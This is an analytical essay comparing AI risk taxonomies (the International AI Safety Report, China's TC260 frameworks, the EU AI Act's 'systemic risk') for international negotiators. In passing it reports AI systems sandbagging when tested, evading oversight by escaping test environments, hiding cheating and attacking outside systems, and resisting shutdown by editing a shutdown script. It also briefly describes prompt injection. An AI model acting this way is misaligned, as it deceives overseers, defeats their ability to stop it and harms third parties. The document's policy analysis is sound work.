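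The first two categories, malicious use and malfunction, depend on what someone intended, while the third, systemic risk, depends on how widely people use the technology. A fault in a model that millions of people rely on could therefore be both. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. This is acceptable in a book of evidence, where one chapter can refer to another, but more awkward when each category has its own negotiators.

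The phrase "developer or user" is also a problem, because the two may want different things. If a user tricks a chatbot into writing a computer virus, the chatbot does what the user intended and what the developer tried to prevent. This is malicious use by the user, but it is also a malfunction from the developer's point of view.

### What the 2026 edition files under malicious use and malfunctions

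The chapter on malicious use covers criminal content (such as fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. In one study it cites, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In an experiment on influence, conversations with AI systems shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

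Malfunctions fall into two categories, reliability failures and loss of control. Reliability failures include false statements, faulty code and bad advice. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such failures are more dangerous in AI agents, because agents can act before anyone checks their work. When several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the rest.

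Some of the contents do not match the headings. The section on manipulation, under malicious use, also covers effects that nobody planned. Bengio and colleagues describe companion apps that developers optimised for engagement and that fostered psychological dependence, and they mention users who took their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots. The Character.AI case is of this kind, and nobody in it meant harm. Conversely, the section on reliability contains a box on deliberate attacks. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them instead of its user's, so the misuse causes the malfunction.

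These placements mean that the report sorts partly by subject. This is understandable, since a reader interested in manipulation will want all of it in one place. But anyone who counts pages or incidents under "malicious use" will include some harm caused without malice.

### Why loss of control counts as a malfunction

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It is classed as a malfunction, like made-up legal citations, because malfunction is defined by comparing what a system does with what its developer or user intended. The most common worry about loss of control is misalignment, in which a system has goals that conflict with people's intentions. A misaligned system may pursue its goals skillfully, but it is still malfunctioning because it isn't doing what its makers wanted.

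Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no more likely to answer correctly. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

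People lose control of an AI system only if it is misaligned, is capable of undermining human control, and is deployed where it has the access to do so. Of these three conditions, only misalignment fits the word "malfunction". Capability is usually a sign that the product works well, and whoever deploys the system decides what access it has.

Two ways of losing control of AI don't fit neatly under malfunction. Someone could instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free, which would be misuse. People could also hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and discuss it partly under systemic risks. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, this happens as companies automate their management one after another, because those that keep human managers can't compete. Eventually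 the automated firms trade mostly with each other and use up resources that people need to live. No single company could have prevented this by repairing its own software.

Treating loss of control as a malfunction makes it mainly a task for developers and technical researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this approach, listing the assessment of loss-of-control risk next to system evaluations. Classifying the risk this way also helps in diplomacy, because engineers from rival countries can discuss a technical fault without accusing each other, which is harder when the subject is an arms race.

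This classification also has drawbacks. Inspectors usually find malfunctions by testing, which works because ordinary faults don't depend on whether anyone is looking. Some models can now recognise when they are in a test, and in experiments some have scored lower on dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would restrict their use. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about accidents in general, noting that an oil spill is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the people cleaning it. An inspection regime designed for unreliable products could therefore pass the systems that matter most.

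The other drawback of a technical heading is that it draws attention away from why companies deploy risky systems. Bengio and colleagues note that competition may push deployers to spend less on safeguards, but they do so in a chapter on malfunctions, while Hendrycks and colleagues give the AI race its own category.

The 2026 edition, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control. Later events make that judgement less reassuring. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* reported in September that agents had broken out of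 containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. The definition of loss of control sets a higher bar, since regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, but these agents did act against instructions and try to avoid detection.

### Three tests of intent

A rule based on intent has to handle harm caused by carelessness. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

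This death was not a case of misuse, because nobody wanted to hurt anyone. Whether it was a malfunction depends on how one reads "as intended". The car behaved as its engineers had set it up to, though they surely didn't intend a death. The case fits naturally under organisational risks in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. In a scheme with only malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, it would probably go under malfunctions, and the meeting would then invite experts on computer vision, even though it was up to managers and regulators to fix the problem.

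People also disagree about whether calling something an "accident" excuses anyone. In the comments on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means a threat to humanity's existence), one person places negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks the word "structural" does suggest that no particular person or organisation was at fault. If so, a company with a poor safety record might prefer to discuss structural risk.

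An obedient model can also harm its own user. For example, a companion chatbot might agree with a user who wants to stop a prescribed medicine. The chatbot did what the user wanted, so judged by the user's intention it did not fail, and there was no malice. The developer may even have trained it to be agreeable in order to keep customers. The case counts as a malfunction if the chatbot's behaviour is compared with what the user would want on reflection, presumably to stay healthy. But someone then has to decide what users really want, and governments with different views on personal freedom will decide differently. Critch and Russell's tree avoids this question because it classifies the harm only by what the creators expected. Large-scale harm of this kind is "worse than expected" if they foresaw no serious risk, and wilful indifference if they foresaw it and carried on.

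The hardest case for the rule is a model that pursues a harmful goal no one gave it. According to Bengio, the agents that broke out of containment were trying to cheat on tasks that people had assigned. Nobody told them to attack another company, so no person misused them. But the attack was also unlike an ordinary malfunction, because the agents took a series of steps towards a result and hid what they were doing, which everyone would call deliberate if employees had done it.

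A scheme can handle this without deciding whether machines have intentions in the human sense. *The AI risk repository* (2024) records cause and intent separately, so coders can enter the attack as both intentional and caused by an AI. Bengio and colleagues define abilities such as deception by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. "Malfunction" then means only that the system departed from what people intended. This definition is workable, but it covers both a calculator that gives a wrong sum and an agent that conceals an attack.

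### Different causes, different remedies

The best argument for sorting by cause is that different causes need different responses. Suppose two governments want to reduce cyberattacks that involve AI. If criminals are the cause, the governments can share information about them and ask AI companies to close their accounts. If agents are breaking out of test environments, the companies need better containment, and police cooperation will not help much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe a structural possibility, in which AI helps attackers more than defenders and so gives each state a reason to break into the other's networks before a crisis starts. In that case the two governments have to agree on restraint.

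The cause of a risk also affects whether a country can address it alone. A country can order its own companies to fix a faulty model. It can do much less about a race, because its companies or its army would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that structural risks often require coordinated action, and that social scientists and historians should join the engineers and security experts who already work on AI policy. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend international coordination against a race, along with biosecurity measures and limits on access against malicious use, outside audits for careless organisations, and more technical research to address rogue AIs.

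The main objection is that most serious harms have several causes. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour sorting by cause, give an example in which a race leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks one of its models, and a malicious person gets hold of it. The last step is misuse, so people using a scheme that allows one category per harm will probably classify it as misuse, which repeats the mistake Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained of. Choosing the "main" cause instead doesn't help much, because the harm depended on all three causes.

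In the first hours after an attack, officials may also have to respond before they can tell whether a person directed the agents. Some remedies work either way. Bengio and colleagues list offline backups, which let a hospital restore its records after an attack, and procedures that keep people able to run critical services when AI fails because of an attack, an error or unexpected behaviour. A meeting organised strictly by cause could easily omit these measures because they address more than one cause.

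The objection rules out filing each harm under a single cause, but the remedies argument still holds, because each cause in the chain has its own remedy. Better security at the company could have stopped the leak, and an agreement between rivals could have eased the pressure to save money on security. Negotiators can therefore keep the three causes as questions to ask about every harm: who meant it, what failed, and what pressures made it likely. For the leaked model, those questions would bring the company's security staff and its competitors into the discussion, as well as the police.

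## China's official division: inherent, application and derivative risks

The Chinese government's main list of AI risks sorts them mostly by level. It comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the administration the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 has published a version of the list every September since 2024. The first had two categories, risks in the technology and risks in its use. In 2025 TC260 added a third for effects on society, and the 2026 version keeps all three.

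The list is voluntary, but parts of it quickly become rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng describes the latest version as a benchmark regulators may use when supervising AI products.

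### Two categories and a table of remedies

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, of which 13 are inherent risks and 13 are application risks. Inherent risks stem from technical flaws, and application risks from people misusing or abusing AI.

| Category | Group | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Unexplainable outputs, bias, fragility, theft or tampering, false answers, inputs designed to mislead the model |
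| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, harmful or poisoned training data, poor labelling, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Software flaws and backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure, interrupted supplies of chips and software |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content, fakes that fool people or identity checks, secrets typed into chatbots, cyberattacks, flaws that spread from one model to others built on it |
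| Application | Real world | Failures in sectors such as energy and transport, crime, weapons |
| Application | Cognition | "Information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their tastes, and cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethics | Discrimination and unequal access to AI, upheaval in work and social order, AI that escapes human control |

"Inherent" is a broader term than "model-level". TC260's inherent risks include model theft, poisoned training data and weaknesses in the computers a model runs on. They also include foreign trade policy, since TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain. An American delegation that agreed to discuss inherent risks, expecting to hear about false answers, could face a complaint about chips, a subject MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks. TC260 doesn't object to export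 controls as such, since its own remedies require anyone supplying AI models abroad to comply with them.

Biased hiring fits both the inherent and application categories. TC260 lists algorithmic bias as an inherent risk, and the use of AI to label groups of people and treat them differently as an ethical risk of applications. Officials can therefore classify a case by the cause of the bias, by where it takes effect, or both, but two officials may file the same complaint under different categories.

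The most practical part of version 1.0 is its closing table, which pairs every risk with one or more of 21 technical measures, and broader groups of risks with government and industry policies. Some of the pairs work well. To counter information cocoons, TC260 wants strict limits on using people's questions to build profiles of them. To prevent AI from helping with weapons, it wants companies to remove features that people might abuse and to trace what customers ultimately use a system for.

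Other remedies in the table hardly match their risks. For criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, the table lists protecting the model from interference while it runs, which would not stop a criminal whose model works properly. For upheaval in employment, it lists filtering data to prevent discrimination and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Neither would help a copywriter who has lost a job. The same emergency controls are the only technical remedy listed for AI that tries to seize control from humans.

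A remedy can also be hard to find in the table. One of the measures for data is to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, which would reduce misuse by changing the model. But this measure is listed in the inherent half of the table and not in the row on weapons, so a regulator who looked up weapons would find only measures for products and customers.

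### A category for effects on society

Version 1.0 classed changes in employment as an application risk, although a company can replace workers with AI without misusing it. Version 2.0, which TC260 released in September 2025, solved this by adding a category of derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists these risks as job replacement, pressure on energy and resources, the amplification of bias, and threats to education and innovation.

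Sheehan and Singer found that TC260 addressed jobs much more directly in 2025 than in 2024, when it had written vaguely of changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". It now predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also warned that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create on their own, and that users could become emotionally dependent on systems that behave like people.

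TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) bases its three risk categories on three descriptions of AI. AI consists of models, data and computing equipment, whose inevitable weaknesses produce inherent risks. It is also a tool that people can use carelessly or maliciously, which produces application risks. Finally, it imitates and extends human intelligence, so it affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. TC260 calls these effects derivative risks.

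The cases below show how this rule differs from sorting by cause.

| Case | TC260, version 1.0 | TC260, from version 2.0 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Inherent | Inherent | Malfunction |
| Voice-clone fraud | Application | Application | Malicious use |
| Biased hiring | Inherent and application | Inherent, and derivative where it deepens prejudice in society | Not covered |
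| Job losses | Application | Derivative | Systemic risk (broad harm from widespread deployment) |
| AI that escapes human control | Application | Derivative | Malfunction |

The two schemes mostly match except on loss of control, which TC260 classes as a derivative risk, alongside unemployment and energy use, rather than with technical faults. A meeting on derivative risks might therefore consist mainly of economists and social scientists, few of whom could judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

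### Loss of control in three places

TC260 warned of loss of control in 2024, before version 2.0, writing that AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power. Version 2.0 changed the remedies more than the warning. Sheehan and Singer report that it adds an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top, and recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also quote Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who saw the attention to extreme risks as one of the most important updates.

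TC260 spreads loss of control across all three categories in version 3.0. Inherent risks include models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box describes reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. Application risks include agents that launch a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Only AI that escapes human control altogether remains a derivative risk.

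This is a sensible division of labour. A developer can test a model for deception before releasing it, and a company that runs agents can limit what those agents can access. TC260 also gives false answers and deceptive behaviour separate entries, which fixes a weakness of the broad label "malfunction". But one event may need two entries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, broke out of a test, which is an inherent risk, and carried out a cyberattack, which is an application risk. If different officials handled the two categories, each would deal with only part of the incident.

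### Models that anyone can download

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese government discussion of risks from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One risk is that a flaw in such a model passes into every product built on it. TC260 had made that point about foundation models in general in 2024. The newer worry was that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, doesn't address the criminals, and Sheehan and Singer find it unsatisfying.

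By 2026 TC260's list of inherent risks included a fuller diagnosis of the problems with both open and closed models. People can remove an open model's safety mechanisms, and its developer can't repair all the copies. The company that makes a closed model also designs its safety rules, which outsiders can hardly check. Criticizing both ways of releasing a model is fair, and it also suits a country whose developers have released so many open models.

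### Five grades of severity

A category shows what sort of risk something is but not how much it matters. In version 2.0, TC260 therefore added five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC, the grade depends on three factors:

- **application scenario:** what people use the system for;
- **level of intelligence:** how capable the system is;
- **application scale:** how widely people use it.

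TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt the grades to their own field. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as still high-level and somewhat bureaucratic.

The three factors describe the system and its use, not the probability of harm, on the assumption that a capable, widely used system in a sensitive setting is also dangerous. This works reasonably well for a hospital's diagnostic software but badly for job losses, because no single application causes them. If a thousand small companies each installed a harmless writing tool, each tool would deserve a low grade, even though together they could put a whole profession out of work. The grades are therefore least useful for the derivative risks that appeared in the same version.

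*面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2025), an article in a Chinese engineering journal, proposes a more numerical method. It sorts the risks of language models into inherent and application risks only, then grades them as high, medium or low with a modified form of DREAD, a scoring method from computer security. The original DREAD considers how much damage an attack would do, how many people it would affect, and how easily attackers could find, exploit and repeat it. Those last three factors bring it closer to measuring probability than TC260's factors do. But DREAD was made for attacks and wouldn't suit job losses either.

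### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. In English discussions of AI, safety usually means protection against accidents and faults, and security means protection against attackers. Translators therefore have to choose between the two, and their choices vary even within one document. On the bilingual cover of version 3.0, TC260 translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a news item about version 1.0, uses "safety" in its headline and "Security" in its text when naming that version.

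This matters when two governments sign a text in both languages. If the English version commits them to cooperate on "AI safety" and the Chinese version on AI *anquan*, the American side may have meant unreliable models and loss of control, while the Chinese side could reasonably read the commitment as covering hacking, the supply of chips and "ideological security", which TC260 names among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. And if an English draft treats safety and security as separate subjects, a plain Chinese translation would use the same word for both.

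"Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) causes similar trouble. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it can mean that something no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. TC260 uses the phrase even more loosely in its English texts, where it also covers AI in transport or energy that goes wrong after improper use or an attack (version 1.0) and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (version 2.0). Neither use meets the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

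The safest remedy is to name the event. "AI agents that break out of a test environment" is clumsier than "AI safety", but it leaves translators much less to decide.

### Chinese schemes outside the standards committee

Other Chinese organisations sort risks differently. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sorts them mainly by cause. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, updated it to version 2.0 in July 2026. The first version, from 2025, has four groups: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Most of these resemble categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, although that report counts loss of control as a malfunction. Researchers from the two countries could therefore use this framework to compare lists fairly easily, but officials who start from TC260's categories would first have to translate between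 categories based on level and categories based on cause.

In its November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference cites TC260's version 3.0 as one of several complementary schemes but sorts risks by their main impact. In one of its examples, fraudsters in the United States used AI-generated voices to pose as senior officials and get into people's accounts. In another, a deepfake video released before Ireland's 2025 presidential election falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A scheme based on cause would class both as misuse, because both were deliberate deceptions. The conference puts only the voice fraud under misuse and crime, because its victims are particular people and organisations, and puts the video under information integrity, because it misleads the public.

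Sorting risks by impact helps set priorities, which TC260's three categories do not do by themselves. The World Internet Conference finds that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already do considerable harm, and it recommends fast containment where harm is frequent and spreads quickly. Effects on jobs and education build up slowly, so governments have time to monitor them and adjust. For harm that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the conference calls for tests before release, capability limits set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down.

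The impact rule does not clearly separate catastrophic risks from misuse. Access to dangerous knowledge falls under misuse and crime, but AI that lowers the barriers to dangerous capabilities falls under catastrophic and existential risk. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both categories. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that one incident often involves several areas.

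### Harm by the state

Version 1.0 treats governments as regulators and as users of AI who can make mistakes. TC260 warns that civil servants may type secrets into a chatbot, and it tells government departments to assess long-term effects, audit their systems and avoid relying completely on AI for decisions. The list doesn't include a government deliberately using AI against its own citizens, such as to track or silence dissidents. The nearest entry concerns AI that analyses people's behaviour and status in order to sort them into groups and discriminate against them. That entry doesn't specify who is responsible, so it could apply to a police force as well as to a bank. Where TC260 does blame states, it is for acts against other countries, such as the export restrictions.

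The treatment of content widens this gap. Because TC260 counts threats to ideological security as a risk, a filter that removes political criticism can count as a safety measure. Sheehan and Singer note that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. A critic of censorship would regard that filter as the harm, but TC260's list has no entry for it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, limits the state itself, for example by restricting how police may use live facial recognition in public places.

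In TC260's defence, a regulator's technical guide for companies is unlikely to criticise the regulator. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it has an official English translation. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly meetings, where China presented a different initiative. The division of duties in version 3.0 fits this reading. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on 央广网, the website of China's national radio, the government is responsible for monitoring and for improving rules and standards, while companies must build safety into every stage of a product's life.

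Version 1.0 also has no entry for an army's own autonomous weapons, or for an AI race between companies or states. In Version 3.0, TC260 comes closer to structural risk by warning that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of cyber capabilities, but it lists this under applications, as a problem of weak defences. These omissions matter more when diplomats use the list to set an agenda, because two governments could spend days on faulty models, criminals and unemployment without discussing what either of them does with AI.

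## Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report* both use the term "systemic risk", but with nearly opposite meanings, so two delegations can misunderstand each other even when they speak the same language. In the Act, it means large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as an epidemic that terrorists start with a model's help. In the report, it means broad harm from widespread deployment, such as copywriters losing their jobs because thousands of companies have bought writing tools. Bengio and colleagues point out the difference in the report's 2026 edition, but only in a footnote.

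### The EU's legal definition

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the products built on it and their users.

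High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Suppose only the two best models today could help a novice make a dangerous virus, but in three years fifty ordinary models could. The danger would have grown, but on a literal reading of the definition it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models and might no longer count as systemic.

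The relative standard keeps the heaviest duties on a few companies. In the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a part of the EU's Code of Practice that the non-profit Future of Life Institute has copied online, the lead drafters say they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. But the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The drafters warn that this threshold, which covered a handful of models when the law passed, could soon cover hundreds. They want the Commission to update it or to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

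The model's provider, the company that develops the model or has it developed and puts it on the market, must assess these risks. Despite its name, the EU's systemic risk is mostly a model-level category, because providers study it by testing the model and reduce it partly by changing the model.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that this leaves a gap. The harm happens in a finished system, such as a chatbot, but the company that built it may escape close oversight unless the product falls under one of the Act's predefined high-risk uses. The Code narrows the gap by asking model providers to consider the software and computing power that others can be expected to combine with the model, but it places no duties on those others.

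### The four risks that providers must always assess

The Commission published the Code in 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed it, according to Bengio and colleagues. Signatories must assess four risks for every model in the category:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
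- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Even "loss of control" has a lower threshold in the Code than in the *International AI Safety Report*, because the Code doesn't require control to be hard or impossible to regain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face therefore come closer to meeting the Code's definition than the report's.

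For each of the four risks, the provider defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each level would require. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the provider must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. The provider must also send the EU's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market.

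The four risks are a minimum, and providers must also look for others, starting from a much longer list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and concentration of power. They then check each candidate against the legal definition, and many probably won't meet it. Job losses, for instance, could be considered under economic security. But writers' monthly earnings on one online platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, when the best models were far weaker than today's. Since those models could already cause this kind of harm, it is hard to call it specific to the most advanced ones. Job losses from a future model that could do nearly every office job might still meet the definition.

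Since the provider makes this judgement about its own product, it has an interest in keeping the list short. Carey complains that the Act lets private companies decide much of what counts as systemic risk. The Code resolves this for the four fixed risks, which a provider cannot exclude, but the complaint still applies to all other risks.

### The report's category in two editions

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described systemic risks as lying "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The EU's definition requires them to be specific to such capabilities, so the two categories have almost nothing in common. The report covers all four of the Code's fixed risks, but classifies them under malicious use and malfunctions rather than as systemic risks.

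The report's own category shrank from six subjects to two between 2025 and 2026, and one of the two is new.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and wages | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | Systemic risk |
| Gap between countries in AI research and development | Systemic risk | No section; related evidence appears under labour markets and risk management |
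| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic risk | Single points of failure become a challenge for risk management; concentration has no section |
| Environment | Systemic risk | Left out |
| Privacy | Systemic risk | Left out |
| Copyright | Systemic risk | Left out as a risk; secrecy about training data, some of it copyrighted, becomes a challenge for risk management |

Bengio and colleagues attribute the omissions to their narrower focus on frontier risks, but their examples include neither the research gap nor market concentration.

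Some of the dropped subjects had fit the category poorly anyway. When a chatbot reveals private details from its training data, the fault is in the model and would exist even if the chatbot had only a hundred users. Copyright disputes often concern how a company gathered its data before deployment. The 2026 definition, which requires harm to result from widespread deployment, suits the two remaining subjects better.

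The 2026 edition's new focus is a weaker reason for dropping the research gap. The 2025 edition attributed the gap mainly to the rising cost of developing advanced models, which keeps out universities and most companies, especially in poorer countries. That cost applies to frontier models, and the 2026 edition estimates that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But the 2026 edition treats the cost as an obstacle to outside scrutiny of AI companies, because few independent researchers can afford to repeat the companies' work. An official from a country without an AI industry could cite the 2025 edition to put dependence on foreign models on an agenda as a systemic risk, but would find much less to cite in the 2026 edition.

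Evidence about the two remaining subjects comes from studies of workers and users, since tests of a model cannot supply it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, though other studies found fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations. On autonomy, one study found that clinicians' performance at detecting tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with it, even though the AI may have worked perfectly.

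### A term borrowed from finance

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that failure will spread through connected institutions. One bank collapses and cannot repay a second, which then cannot repay a third, until even firms that never dealt with the first bank cannot borrow. Carey quotes a definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott, who contrast "breakdowns in an entire system" with breakdowns in its parts. Carey's example is the mortgage crisis of 2008. In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied the term to other systems on which societies depend, such as health, transport and telecommunications. The EU later used the term, without defining it, in its law on large online platforms.

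Both AI meanings keep part of this idea. The EU's definition still involves harm that spreads, but the risk no longer has to start inside the system it damages. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a systemic risk still damages a whole economy or society, but nothing has to spread, since a thousand companies can each decide separately to stop using copywriters.

The closest AI equivalent of a banking crisis is a single point of failure. If hospitals, banks and schools rely on the same model, one fault could disrupt them all at once. The report no longer classes this risk as systemic, and it may not fit the EU's definition either, because an outdated model with enough customers could cause the same disruption as an advanced one.

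### An attempt to cover the whole field

Uuk and colleagues (2024) tried to collect all the academic literature on the subject for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 to check more closely, and the team analyzed 86 of those. They identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it, such as competitive pressure, opaque models and people's tendency to trust automated advice.

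The paper adopts the EU's legal definition but applies it to "large-scale societal risks" in general. Its search terms included "societal impact" and "structural risk", and the team did not require a risk to depend on the most capable models. As a result, much of the taxonomy is closer to the *International AI Safety Report*'s meaning of "systemic risk" than to the EU's. The EU's lists in the Code leave out much of what the taxonomy's 13 categories cover.

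| Place in the EU's Code | Categories of Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Among the four risks that providers must always assess | Control; warfare (which here means weapons of mass destruction) |
| Partly among the four | Security (cyberattacks, but not arms races); information, democracy and fundamental rights (where the harm comes from manipulation) |
| Only among the further examples | Discrimination; economy; environment; harms to non-humans; concentrated power |
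| In neither list | Governance; irreversible change |

A company that assessed only the four fixed risks would therefore ignore seven of the 13 categories and cover another four in part. The further examples add five of those seven, provided the risk meets the legal definition. The other two, governance and irreversibility, are understandably missing. "Governance" refers to regulators failing to keep up with AI, which a company can hardly assess as a property of its model. The Code treats irreversibility as a feature that makes other risks more serious.

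The taxonomy is a first version based on a quick review of the papers. Uuk and colleagues do not judge which risks are plausible, so the taxonomy is better evidence of what academics worry about than of what is likely to happen. The paper's most important observation for negotiators is that systemic risks seldom have a single source and tend to build up gradually, like climate change. If so, testing one company's model before release will miss most of them. Uuk and colleagues still want providers to bear responsibility for the costs to society, but they do not work out how to divide those costs among many companies and their customers.

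### What two negotiators have agreed to

An official from the EU's AI Office and a foreign adviser who learned the subject from the *International AI Safety Report* could both be satisfied with a joint statement promising to "prioritise systemic risk" without realising that they mean different things by the term.

The EU official has promised to concentrate on perhaps a dozen companies. Their models need tests for risks such as weapons assistance, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and the companies should hold back any model whose risks are unacceptable. For the next meeting, the official invites specialists in biosecurity and model testing. The adviser has promised to study how AI affects jobs and people's ability to think for themselves, and invites labour economists and psychologists. Governments, schools and employers would carry out most of the adviser's proposed measures,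 such as better employment data, retraining and lessons in using AI.

Worse, each has agreed to put the other's main concern second. The adviser classes biological weapons as malicious use, while the EU official doesn't count most job losses as systemic, so a promise to put systemic risk first gives lower priority to weapons under one scheme and to most job losses under the other. If the two governments set up a joint fund, each can cite that promise to accuse the other of spending the money on the wrong subject.

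In some cases, the negotiators might not notice the misunderstanding for a while. Both might want to discuss companion chatbots, the adviser because of emotional dependence and the EU official because public mental health is among the Code's further examples. They would disagree only when they discussed remedies. The adviser might propose a study of users over several years, while the official would first have to ask whether the harm requires a frontier model. A cheap older model can probably keep a lonely teenager talking just as well.

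Both uses of the term are reasonable. A law that imposes duties has to identify who must carry them out, and a provider can test its own model but cannot control unemployment. A scientific report doesn't impose duties, and it would be incomplete without harms that are nobody's particular responsibility. In a joint statement, the negotiators could replace the term with two commitments, one on what the developers of the most capable models must test and another on how governments will track the effects of AI on work and autonomy. Separating the commitments might show that the negotiators agree on only one.

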